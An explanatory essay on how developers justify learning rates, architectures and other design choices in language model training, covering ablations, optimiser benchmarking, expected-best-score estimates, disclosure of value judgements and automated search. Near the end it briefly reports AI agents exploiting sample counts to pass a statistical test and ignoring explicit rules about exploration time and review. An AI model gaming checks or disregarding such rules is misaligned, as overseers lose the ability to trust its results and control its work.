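Even a complete, fully verified record of how the first Apertus was trained would not show whether the peak learning rate of the 70-billion-parameter model was a good choice. The rate was 0.00001, about a tenth of the smaller model's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues admit that a tight schedule kept them from working out proper rules for the learning rate or trying more values at full scale.

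The record would also show that near the end of the run, after 13.5 trillion tokens, the team began to lower the learning rate and switched to its best data. This normally makes the loss fall faster and test scores jump, which happened with the 8-billion model but hardly at all with the 70-billion one. The developers had the data, the code, the logs and every checkpoint, but they wrote that the reason "remains unclear". Their main guess was that the peak learning rate had been too low. A year later, Xu and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint saved before the switch, using unchanged data and several peak rates, and found that twice the original rate worked better. These new training runs were needed to support the guess, and they still don't establish that the low rate caused the missing improvement.

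## Justifying architecture and hyperparameter choices

The Apertus team recorded its peak learning rate and admitted that it had not properly tested the alternatives. Few developers are so candid. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge et al. (2019) checked fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language technology. They found that 74 per cent reported at least some of the hyperparameters of their best model, 10 per cent reported how many settings the researchers had tried, and 8 per cent reported the range searched. Without the number of settings tried, readers could copy the reported ones but couldn't tell how many alternatives they had beaten.

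The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its learning-rate schedules in detail. For its first language model, it kept the rate constant for 80 per cent of training and then lowered it in two steps, each lasting 10 per cent of training. For DeepSeek-V2 it changed the proportions to 60, 30 and 10, and for V3 it used a more elaborate curve. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), its account of building the small language model SmolLM3, notes that the V2 and V3 reports include no ablations for these changes, so readers can only guess why DeepSeek made them.

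To justify a choice, a developer has to name the alternatives, the standard for comparing them, and the evidence. The K2 team's batch-size test had all three. The standard tends to get the least attention, although changing it can reverse the choice. For example, the setting with the lowest loss may make training less stable or need more memory than a phone has.

### Grounds for a choice, from strong to weak

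The table ranks the usual grounds by how well they support the claim that a setting will suit a particular model.

| Ground | What the developer does | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ablation | Changes one choice near full scale, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect | Expensive, and the effect may depend on the other settings |
| 2. Extrapolation | Finds a trend in small experiments and extends it to the large model | The trend may not continue |
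| 3. Theory | Derives the setting from a mathematical account of training | The assumptions may not hold |
| 4. Domain knowledge | Reasons from facts about the task or the data | Intuitions about what helps a model learn are often wrong |
| 5. Convention | Copies a setting that worked for someone else | Perhaps nobody ever compared it with anything |
| 6. Cost | Takes what the budget, deadline or software allows | No evidence about quality |

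The order is rough. A chemist who knows that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged has a better reason to build that fact into a model than a small ablation could provide. Domain knowledge has been less reliable in language modelling. For example, Hugging Face cites research in which training on scientific papers, which look like ideal material, failed to improve models and could even hurt small ones. It attributes this to the papers being highly specialised and written in a narrow academic style.

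Theory is useful when a developer can't afford many tests. Suppose that a team enlarges its batch and wants to know how to change the learning rate. If the gradient from one example has variance σ², the average over B examples has variance σ²/B. The update multiplies this average by the learning rate η, so the variance of the update is η²σ²/B. When the batch becomes k times larger, multiplying the learning rate by √k leaves that variance where it was:

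(√k η)² σ² / (kB) = η²σ² / B

This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language model developers use AdamW, an optimiser that also scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. AdamW's other settings can also interact with the batch size in ways the derivation doesn't cover. The square-root rule therefore gives a sensible first value to test.

DeepSeek chose the learning rate and batch size for its first large language model by extrapolating from small ones. It trained small models with many combinations of the two settings, at a range of computing budgets, and kept the combinations whose loss was close to the best. When it plotted these settings against the budget on logarithmic scales, they fell roughly on straight lines, which it extended to the large model's budget. The team also found that a fairly wide band of settings worked about equally well, so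 the prediction didn't have to be exact. Trends from small experiments can still fail at full scale. Doubling the learning rate helped in the Apertus team's small experiments but not in its full run, which was abandoned. Hugging Face trusts a small experiment that shows a change is harmful, but wants longer training before it accepts that a change helps.

Thousands of runs have shown that the conventional settings don't fail badly, but this is much weaker evidence that they are the best available. The developers of Llama and DeepSeek used the same three AdamW values across three generations of each model. A member of the Hugging Face team, explaining why nearly everyone uses AdamW, suggests that "people are lazy" and adds that changing a core component is risky and expensive to test.

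Compute limits are often the real reason for a design choice, and it is fine to say so, even though they are the weakest evidence that the choice is good. The SmolLM3 team trained the model on 11 trillion tokens because they had 384 GPUs for about a month. Hardware efficiency is also a good reason to choose between options that perform about equally in an ablation. The team tried batch sizes between 2 and 4 million tokens, found little difference in loss or test scores, and chose the one that made the best use of the hardware.

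### Two ablations from SmolLM3

Hugging Face ran most of its architecture tests by training a model with about 1.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text. Each run took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The rule was to change one thing at a time, which was harder to follow than it sounds.

One test concerned memory. Language models of this type contain attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens. Each head uses two stored lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters would need 20 gigabytes to store them for 8,192 tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads and 8 sets needs a quarter of the memory.

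The team compared the standard version, which has 32 sets, with versions that have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Fewer sets also mean fewer parameters, and a larger model has an advantage whatever its attention mechanism. To keep the sizes similar, the team cut the standard version from 16 layers to 14, reducing it from 1.34 billion parameters to 1.20 billion. The comparison therefore changed the depth as well as the attention. Narrowing the layers instead would have changed the width. The versions with 16, 8 and 4 sets roughly matched standard attention, but those with 2 and 1 did clearly worse.

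Grouped-query attention matched the standard kind on quality and used less memory, so the playbook's claim in its heading that it "beats" the standard kind holds only for memory. The playbook is also inconsistent about the baseline, which has 8 sets in the text and 4 in the table. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the post that announced the model, reports the same main finding from a larger test, run at the full size of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Neither test included multi-head latent attention, a rival method from DeepSeek that compresses the store further, because Hugging Face's training software did not support it.

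The other test concerned the vocabulary. A language model has an input table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output table that turns the model's final list into a score for every possible next token. With 128,256 tokens and lists of 2,048 numbers, each table has about 263 million parameters. A designer can eliminate one of them by using the same table for both jobs.

| Version | Layers | Parameters | Result |
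|---|---|---|---|
| One shared table | 16 | 1.2 billion | Matched the largest model on all benchmarks but one |
| Two tables | 16 | 1.46 billion | The reference for comparison |
| Two tables, fewer layers | 12 | 1.2 billion | Higher loss and lower scores than both others |

The third model makes this a good ablation. The first two show that sharing cuts the number of parameters by 18 per cent with almost no loss of quality. The third shows that a model limited to 1.2 billion parameters performs better with more layers than with a second table.

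The team used 1,000 questions from each benchmark. If a model answers half of them correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a real difference. The team looked for agreement across several benchmarks and the loss curve, which is stronger evidence.

Choosing the learning rate took more judgement. In full-size runs of 100 billion tokens, 0.0002 was much better than 0.0001, and 0.0003 was slightly better still. The team chose 0.0002 because a higher rate brings more risk of instability in a run 110 times as long. This is reasonable, but it is based mainly on a risk that the short runs couldn't measure.

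Hugging Face's choice of optimiser shows how an ablation can mislead careful people. On a model with 1 billion parameters, two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than AdamW when well tuned. At 3 billion parameters both diverged more often, so the team went back to AdamW. After finishing these tests, the team discovered a bug in the code that splits a model across GPUs, which had given part of the model badly initialised weights. The bug may have caused the divergence, but Hugging Face has not confirmed this, so it is not known whether its reason for rejecting Muon was sound.

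The whole project included more than 100 ablations, which used 115,200 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Debugging and a restart took another 46,080. Most developers can't test every choice on this scale, and a frank justification would list the ones that went untested.

### How tuning effort distorts comparisons

An ablation compares two options fairly only if the developer has put equal effort into both. Comparisons of optimisers often don't meet this condition. Inventors of rivals to AdamW have claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, which usually means reaching the same loss with that many times fewer tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had used settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a model with about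 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. An inventor who tuned a new optimiser but not AdamW could therefore have reported a twofold speedup that came entirely from the tuning.

Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights a little at each step. Its best value was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would favour one of them. Wen and colleagues instead tuned eleven optimisers separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change improved the results. After that, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking could also change late in a run as the learning rate came down, so comparing half-trained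 models might give the wrong ranking.

Another careful study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* by Semenov and colleagues (2025), ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars. Wen and colleagues attributed the difference largely to batch size. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. Each team probably chose batch sizes to suit its hardware, so the winning optimiser may have depended on the hardware too.

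Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks. They found that Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used the right rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for model size. Under the wrong rules, the advantage soon vanished. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models, so imperfect rules could explain part of the decline they saw. But their figure of 1.1 also comes from training on eight times the standard amount of data for a model's size, while Qiu and colleagues used roughly the standard amount, so both results could be correct for their own conditions.

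### The expected best score after n trials

If researchers can't equalise the tuning, they can at least report it. Dodge, Card and colleagues proposed a way to do so that requires no extra experiments. Suppose that a researcher draws n settings at random, trains a model with each and keeps the best validation score. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

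P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ

The chance that the best score is exactly v is the chance that it is at most v, minus the chance that it is below v. Multiplying each possible score by its chance and adding up gives the expected best score:

E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ − P(one trial < v)ⁿ]

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researcher estimates them from the trials already run. If three of five trials scored 64 or less, the estimate of P(one trial ≤ 64) is 3/5.

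In an invented example, method A scored 60, 62, 64, 70 and 80 in five trials, and method B scored 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. With one trial, the expected best score is the average, 67.2 for A and 70 for B. With five trials, the chance that A's best score is at most 70 is (4/5)⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that it is 80 is about 0.67. The same calculation gives chances of 0.25 for 70, 0.07 for 64, 0.01 for 62 and almost nothing for 60. Weighting each score by its chance gives an expected best of 76.2 for A. The same chances applied to B's scores give 71.6.

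| Trials | A | B | A, without replacement | B, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

B is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, and A is better for anyone who can run more. Readers would not have learned this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 80 and 72.

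Dodge, Card and colleagues found the same pattern in real comparisons. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a task that involved sorting text into five grades of sentiment. The best network scored 40.5 per cent and the best logistic regression 39.8, but with fewer than about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. They also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, would take about 55 random trials, or 18 days on one GPU. The original paper did not mention such a search. BiDAF's inventors may have needed fewer trials because they had good intuitions, which a newcomer would lack.

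In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary. The formula assumes that scores are drawn from the observed trials with replacement. Five draws from A's scores can therefore include 62 twice, and they miss 80 about a third of the time. Drawing without replacement removes the bias and gives the last two columns of the table. In a simulation based on real results, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula, applied to 25 trials, ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for n between 20 and 25. They also tested a common way of attaching 95 per cent confidence intervals to the estimate, and found that by n = 20 the intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

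Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but defended the original formula because the unbiased version varies more from one set of trials to the next. In the example, the unbiased estimate for A at five trials is A's highest score, so a single lucky run determines the result. They took 100 real trials of each of two classifiers, repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30, and found that the unbiased formula gave the worse classifier the higher estimate more often than the original did. That is a good reason to prefer the original for choosing between methods, though its estimates of the expected score are too low on average. If researchers publish all their scores, readers can calculate both estimates.

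No version of the formula is enough to make a comparison fair. Dodge, Card and colleagues acknowledge that 50 trials of a familiar method may be more useful than 50 of a new one, because other people's experience has already narrowed the range of hyperparameter values worth searching.

### The choice of search range

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed how much depends on that range. They repeated a well-known comparison between plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, on a standard image classifier. The original researchers had searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Under those conditions SGD reached higher test accuracy. Cooper and colleagues then also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's update:

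w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of past gradients and v is a running average of their squares. When the search included ε, the optimisers performed about equally well. Only the search without ε supports the conclusion that SGD is better than Adam.

The formula makes the second result less surprising. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam becomes SGD with momentum, a common variant that uses averaged gradients. A wide enough search over ε therefore includes settings very close to SGD, so a well-tuned Adam shouldn't do much worse than SGD. Leaving ε at its default excluded those settings.

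Statistical tests do not protect against this. They can show that a gap found in one search is too large to come from random seeds, but not that it would appear in a different search. The uncertainty comes from the researcher's choice of search range, and Cooper and colleagues argue that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to that choice.

Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, based on Descartes' evil demon. The demon can run any searches it likes within a time limit, delete any of the logs, and hand over the rest. A researcher should conclude that one method is better only if the demon could not have produced logs that supported the opposite. Cooper and colleagues designed a form of random search and proved that it meets this standard. Their proof guarantees that another search within the same limit would not have contradicted the conclusion, but not that the conclusion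 is true. Few developers will go that far, but anyone who claims that one setting is better than another can report the range searched and explain why they chose its limits, even if a program ran the search.

### Value judgements behind a design

Sometimes even perfect experiments can't settle a design choice. Suppose a hospital can set up a screening program in two ways. For every 1,000 patients, the cautious setting misses 10 sick people and sends 200 healthy ones for needless tests, while the other setting misses 30 and sends 50. The cautious setting makes 210 errors and the other makes 80, so a developer who counts all errors equally will choose the second. But suppose missing an illness is as bad as r needless tests, where r is a number that no ablation can provide. The cautious setting is then better when 10r + 200 < 30r + 50, which simplifies to r > 7.5.

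Several researchers have argued that developers should disclose judgements of this kind. Their reasoning fits together as follows:

1. Building a model involves choices that competent people could reasonably make differently.
2. Some of these choices affect who benefits, who loses and which mistakes occur.
3. Nobody can reliably recover the rejected options, or the reasons for rejecting them, from the finished model or from an explanation of one of its outputs.
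4. People who regulate the model, rely on it or live with its decisions need those reasons to judge whether it is acceptable.
5. Developers are able to write the reasons down.
6. Developers should therefore disclose the value judgements behind their designs.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) mainly supports the third premise. A lender may be able to say which facts led a model to refuse a loan, but that doesn't settle whether it was right to use them. Selbst and Barocas want designers to document the values and constraints behind how they framed the problem, how these shaped the model, and how people use its outputs.

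Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) call their version "design publicity". They treat a model as something people made for a purpose, and argue that its makers should publish the goal, the measure of success, and evidence of how far the model achieves the goal. They also argue that if the goal and the level of performance are justifiable, and the institution applies the model consistently, the resulting decisions are justified too, including those based on mistaken predictions. This argument may not satisfy a person wrongly refused a loan, but it explains why Loi and colleagues consider public reasons for the design more important than an account of each decision.

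Ratti and Graves (2022), in *Explainable machine learning practices*, apply the argument to medicine. The philosopher Alex London had proposed that doctors can trust a tool without understanding its calculations if it passes strict empirical tests. Ratti and Graves agree with much of this but think a regulator judging reliability also needs an explanation of how the developers built the tool. Different technical choices can lead to different outcomes or serve different purposes, so developers should justify their choices and state the technical and ethical preferences behind them.

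The fifth premise is practical, and Enni and Assent (2021) offer a method for it in *Learning by Design*. They reduce the design of a model to eight questions and answer them for an invented photo-sorting program modelled on AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier.

| Question | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Recognising common objects in photographs | To help social-media users sort their pictures |
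| Which examples show the desired behaviour? | The ImageNet collection, plus altered copies | It is large and should resemble users' pictures |
| Which features of the examples matter? | 256 × 256 pixels in three colours | This format preserves the positions of pixels |
| What patterns should the model use? | A convolutional network with eight layers | Shapes and textures depend on neighbouring pixels |
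| How does training rank competing models? | By their predictions, with a penalty for large weights | The penalty reduces overfitting |
| How does training search for the best one? | SGD with momentum | It has worked on similar networks |
| What form should the output take? | The single most probable label | Sorting requires one label per picture |
| How will the developers evaluate it in use? | Accuracy of the first guess and the first five, plus manual checks | They want to know which pictures cause errors |

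Someone outside the field could follow most of this and object to it, which is an advantage. But the justification is uneven, since hardly any of the reasons mention an alternative and the reason for using SGD is convention. The answer about patterns is the most useful because experiments can contradict the expectation it states. Researchers had assumed that such networks build up increasingly complex shapes, but later tests found that they relied heavily on texture.

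### How far disclosure of values can go

The philosopher Rune Nyrup has set out limits to this approach. He calls a decision value-laden if its reasonable alternatives differ in their possible effects on things people care about, whether or not anyone was thinking about values at the time. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency that disclosure might provide. *Epistemic transparency* covers the uncertainties and justifications behind a decision. *Retrospective value transparency* covers the values that motivated or influenced it, as in a conflict-of-interest statement. *Prospective value transparency* covers how relying on the result could affect what people value, as in a warning that a tool misses more illness in one group than another.

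Nyrup tests disclosure against three ways in which values enter a model. The first is problem formulation, in which developers turn a vague goal into something measurable. A company that wants to predict who will be a "good employee" could ask managers to rate teamwork, which may reproduce their prejudices, or use sales figures, which capture only part of what it wants. Retrospective transparency works well here because the developers can explain what they wanted to measure and why they settled for sales figures.

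Inductive risk, the risk of making one kind of error rather than another, is harder to disclose fully. Developers can disclose the weight they gave to missed illnesses, but their data may contain a bias they don't know about. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their health care. Less was spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers could have sincerely explained that spending data was plentiful and seemed a reasonable stand-in for need, but finding the harm required separate data on how ill the patients were.

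The third source is specification gaming, in which training produces a model that satisfies the formal objective but not the purpose behind it. One skin lesion classifier learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because doctors more often photograph malignant lesions next to one. Nobody chose to rely on rulers, so an account of the developers' motives would not have mentioned them. Nyrup thinks this creates serious difficulties even for prospective transparency, because developers can't warn people about an effect they haven't discovered.

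Supporters of disclosure could reply that design publicity already includes evidence of performance, so it isn't limited to motives. This evidence helps with inductive risk only if it is independent of the training data. For example, the health program might have looked excellent if it was measured by how well it predicted spending.

A better reply is that a written rationale helps people trace the cause of a harm once someone has found it. A reader who knows that the health program used spending as a proxy for need can see at once where it went wrong. Nyrup himself accepts that developers can often trace a problem back in this way. Enni and Assent add that a statement of intended behaviour helps separate design faults from coding faults. If the skin classifier's developers had written that it should judge by the lesion alone, its reliance on the ruler would have counted as a failure by their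 own standard, though someone would still have had to notice it.

Nyrup's objections therefore barely weaken the claim that developers should disclose their value judgements. He describes the three kinds of transparency as complementary, and none as a complete solution. His objections do refute the stronger claim that a full set of reasons would reveal all the values a model promotes. They also weaken the fifth premise, since developers can only write down judgements they know they made.

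### Reasons written after the result

Even developers may misremember why they made a choice. Hugging Face says that published reports show what worked, with some "rosy retrospection", and leave out the dead ends. If a team tries ten settings, keeps the best and then explains why it worked best, that explanation is a hypothesis. It may be right, but the team can't test it with the same result that suggested it.

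Document masking is a design choice with several plausible justifications. When developers pack several short documents into one training sequence, masking prevents the model from using one document to predict text in another. Two research groups found that this improved training but explained it differently. Zhao and colleagues (2024) thought that masking removed noise from unrelated text, while Zhu and colleagues (2025) thought that models learn better from shorter contexts, which masking in effect provides. Zhu and colleagues compared masking with packing related documents together, which should remove much of the noise without shortening the context. Masking still did better, which favours their explanation. Hugging Face saw almost no difference when it tested masking on short contexts, but adopted it because it speeds up training on long ones. If its team had given only one of the published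 explanations, readers would have had a plausible reason but not the team's actual one.

A dated record made before the experiment guards against this. Enni and Assent compare their eight answers to preregistration, in which scientists publish a plan before collecting data. Sculley and colleagues (2018) recommended that machine-learning researchers keep a time-stamped document of results throughout a project, as other experimental scientists do. A useful record of a design choice includes the alternatives, the range and number of trials for each, the measure of success, the smallest difference that would change the decision, and the expected result and the reason for it. The developer can later add the result and the team's decision without altering the original entry.

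Such a record makes selective reporting easier to detect. If the plan listed twenty trials and the report describes twelve, a reader can ask about the other eight. Failed predictions, which are often the most informative part, also stay visible. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan would prove that it existed by a certain date, but not that the team hadn't already run the experiment in private. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor plan. A researcher could have preregistered the comparison between SGD and Adam with ε left at its default and reached the same misleading conclusion.

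Plans also have to change, as they did repeatedly in the Apertus project, so the record needs dated amendments with reasons. A researcher comparing methods A and B might plan one trial of each and later find money for five. The change is legitimate if the researcher records it before seeing the scores, because someone who has already seen them could choose the number of trials that makes a particular method win.

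## When automated search makes the design choices

Many developers let a search program choose hyperparameters, and some let one choose the architecture too, because it can run the trials that a researcher would otherwise run by hand. The program usually logs every trial, so the record of settings tried is often better than one a person would have kept. How much readers can learn from that record about the reasons for a choice depends on how the program searches.

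### The outer loop

Training adjusts the weights in an inner loop, and automated search puts a second loop around it:

1. A person defines the search space, for example learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and networks of 4 to 16 layers.
2. The program proposes a configuration, which is one value for each setting.
3. It trains a model with that configuration.
4. It scores the model on validation data.
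5. It updates its rule for making proposals and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, express the goal as a formula:

λ* ∈ arg max Val(λ, D), over all λ in Λ

Λ is the search space, λ is one configuration, D is the dataset, and Val is the average validation score of models trained with λ. A real search evaluates only a small part of Λ, so it returns the best configuration it evaluated.

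Random search draws every configuration by chance, without using earlier results to choose the next one. If someone asks why a model has a learning rate of 0.0037, the developer can answer that it scored highest of the 60 rates drawn. This explains why the developer kept that rate, but there was no reason to try it in particular.

Bayesian optimisation does have reasons for its proposals. After each trial it refits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the error of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule then proposes the configuration with the lowest value of

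m(λ) − τ s(λ)

where m is the predicted error, s is the uncertainty and τ sets how much the search values exploration. Suppose the surrogate predicts an error of 10 per cent for setting A, with an uncertainty of 1, and 12 per cent for setting B, with an uncertainty of 4. If τ is 0.1, the values are 9.9 and 11.6, so the program tries A. If τ is 2, they are 8 and 4, and it tries B because so little is known about it. Anyone with the log can recompute this. It explains why the program ran a trial, though, and the developer still has only the score as a reason for adopting the result.

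Architecture search uses the same loop, but the settings are the types of layer and the connections between them. Evolutionary versions copy a network that scored well, change the copy at random and keep it if it scores better. The log is then a family tree that shows which change came before each improvement, but not why it helped. Training thousands of networks takes a lot of compute, so other versions train one large network that contains all the candidates and score each candidate using the shared weights. A candidate might rank differently if it were trained alone, so the log is poor evidence that the winner is the best candidate until someone retrains the top few separately.

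### A design choice that becomes a calculation

Gaussian process regression, the kernel method in which fitting can also settle the kernel's own settings, is the clearest case of a search with a stated reason for its answer. It treats the values at any set of points as draws from a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives their covariance. With the Gaussian kernel, two points x and x′ have covariance

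k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The hyperparameter ℓ, the length-scale, sets how far apart two points can be before their values are practically unrelated. A designer could pick ℓ by hand. The usual alternative is to choose the value that makes the observed data most probable, by maximising the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y | X, ℓ) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

Here y holds the n observed values, X the points where they were observed, and K the covariances between all pairs of points, with any measurement noise added on the diagonal. The first term measures fit and falls when the observations are unlikely under the kernel. The second, the complexity term, penalises flexible kernels because they spread their probability over many possible datasets and so give less to each. It does this through the determinant |K|, which is larger when the kernel lets the observations vary more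 independently. The third term is the same for every ℓ.

Two noise-free observations are enough to show the trade-off. Let the points be one unit apart, with values of 1 and 0.6.

| Length-scale | Fit term | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.68 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 7 | −4.26 | 1.95 | −2.31 |

At a length-scale of 0.3, the kernel treats the points as unrelated, and it scores lower because it would have fit almost any pair of values. At 7, the two values should be nearly equal, but they differ by 0.4. The sum is highest at a length-scale of about 2.4.

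This calculation explains why the length-scale is 2.4, and anyone with the two observations can repeat it. Roscher and colleagues describe this as a shift from design transparency to algorithmic transparency, and the calculation is surely a better reason than a software default. They also note that the choice now depends on the training data. If the second value had been −0.6, the likelihood would have kept rising as the length-scale shrank. The program would then have returned the shortest length-scale it was allowed to try, so whoever set that limit would in effect have chosen the length-scale.

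The calculation also doesn't justify using a Gaussian kernel unless someone includes other kernels in the comparison. With more data, the likelihood can have several peaks, so the result may depend on where the search starts. Someone also chose to maximise the likelihood rather than minimise the error on held-out data, and minimising that error can favour a different length-scale.

### What people still have to justify

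Someone has to choose the search space, the score, the budget and the stopping rule for every automated search. The search space matters most when the best configuration found lies at its edge, as with the length-scale above, because a better one may lie just outside. The choice of search space can also determine the result of a comparison before any trial runs, as it did when researchers left one of Adam's constants out of the search.

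The stopping rule matters because scores are noisy. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good and each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 100 will appear about 1.25 points better than average. A program that keeps searching until some configuration beats a target will eventually succeed by luck.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, had to make all four decisions when it gave the search to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, starting from a recipe that took 3,290. The company decided which parts of the recipe the agents could edit and gave each agent eight GPUs. To claim a record,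 an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 cut the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand. Prime Intellect added these rules after agents in earlier runs exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

People may contribute more than they realise by specifying how a search is scored. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments, scoring the best human expert on each task as 1. When the models were not told how they would be scored on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, though four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its sets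 from its own training data, and these sets often predicted the real score poorly. When an agent builds its own evaluation set, it chooses the score as well as the settings, and someone ought to check both.

Agents may also disregard a budget or a stopping rule. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in one study ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. When this happens, the written plan doesn't reliably show how the search ended.

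### Tools that explain a search

A log of several hundred trials is hard to read, so researchers have built tools to summarise it. Functional ANOVA is one of the oldest. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes how the tool fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the configurations and scores from a search. The tool then divides the variance of the predicted scores among the hyperparameters and their combinations. If changes in the learning rate alone account for 60 per cent of the variance, its importance is 0.6.

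A few configurations with very high errors can distort these percentages. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), they made every individual hyperparameter look unimportant, and the researchers got a better estimate by using only the best configurations. The percentages can also be wrong if the forest fits badly, so *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets* (2022) tests the forest's predictions first and discards any forest that predicts poorly. Even a reliable percentage doesn't show whether the developer should raise or lower the setting.

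A partial dependence plot does. It fixes one hyperparameter, say the learning rate, at a value v, predicts the error for n different choices of all the other settings, and averages:

average error at v = (1/n) Σ m(v, other settings i)

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, warn that the curve can mislead after Bayesian optimisation. An efficient search runs most of its trials in promising regions, so the surrogate has little data from the rest, but the average gives every region equal weight. They therefore draw a confidence band around the curve, based on the surrogate's uncertainty. The band's exact width depends on the correlations between the surrogate's errors at different points, and it will be wrong if the surrogate's kernel is wrong. A simpler version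 averages the variances and ignores the correlations, which can only make the band wider. Moosbauer and colleagues also split the search space into regions, so that a user can read the curve where the surrogate's uncertainty is low and disregard it elsewhere.

HyperSHAP gives the fullest account of the three. It needs a default configuration, the search space, and either the ability to train more models or a surrogate that predicts their scores. For an *ablation* account, it also needs the configuration that the search returned, and it scores every configuration that combines values from that one and the default. For a *tunability* account, it finds the best score that can be reached by changing only the chosen hyperparameters and leaving the others at their defaults. An invented search over two hyperparameters shows how the accounts can differ.

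| Hyperparameters changed from the default | Score with the returned values | Best score with any values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Learning rate | 78 | 78 |
| Momentum | 71 | 78 |
| Both | 79 | 80 |

The tool then calculates a Shapley value for each hyperparameter, a measure from game theory that averages its contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. In the ablation account, the learning rate adds 8 points whether it comes first (70 to 78) or second (71 to 79), so its value is 8. Momentum's value is 1. In the tunability account, each adds 8 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so both get 5. HyperSHAP also reports the interaction between them, which in this second account is 80 − 78 − 78 + 70 = −6. It is negative because the gains from the two hyperparameters largely overlap.

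A developer with only the ablation account would report that the learning rate was the choice that mattered. That is a fair description of this search, but tuning momentum alone would have worked just as well. Wever and colleagues found the same pattern in a real benchmark based on a language model. Justifying a design involves comparing it with alternatives, so the tunability account is more useful for that purpose.

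It also avoids a quirk of measuring importance by variance. Suppose that one hyperparameter has two possible values and another has ten, and that each adds one point to the score only at its best value. If all values are equally likely, the variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The second hyperparameter looks less important only because its best value is rarer, whereas the tunability account gives both an importance of 1. Wever and colleagues compared the tools in practice by running new searches restricted to the two hyperparameters that each tool ranked highest. The searches based on HyperSHAP's rankings reached better scores than those based on functional ANOVA's.

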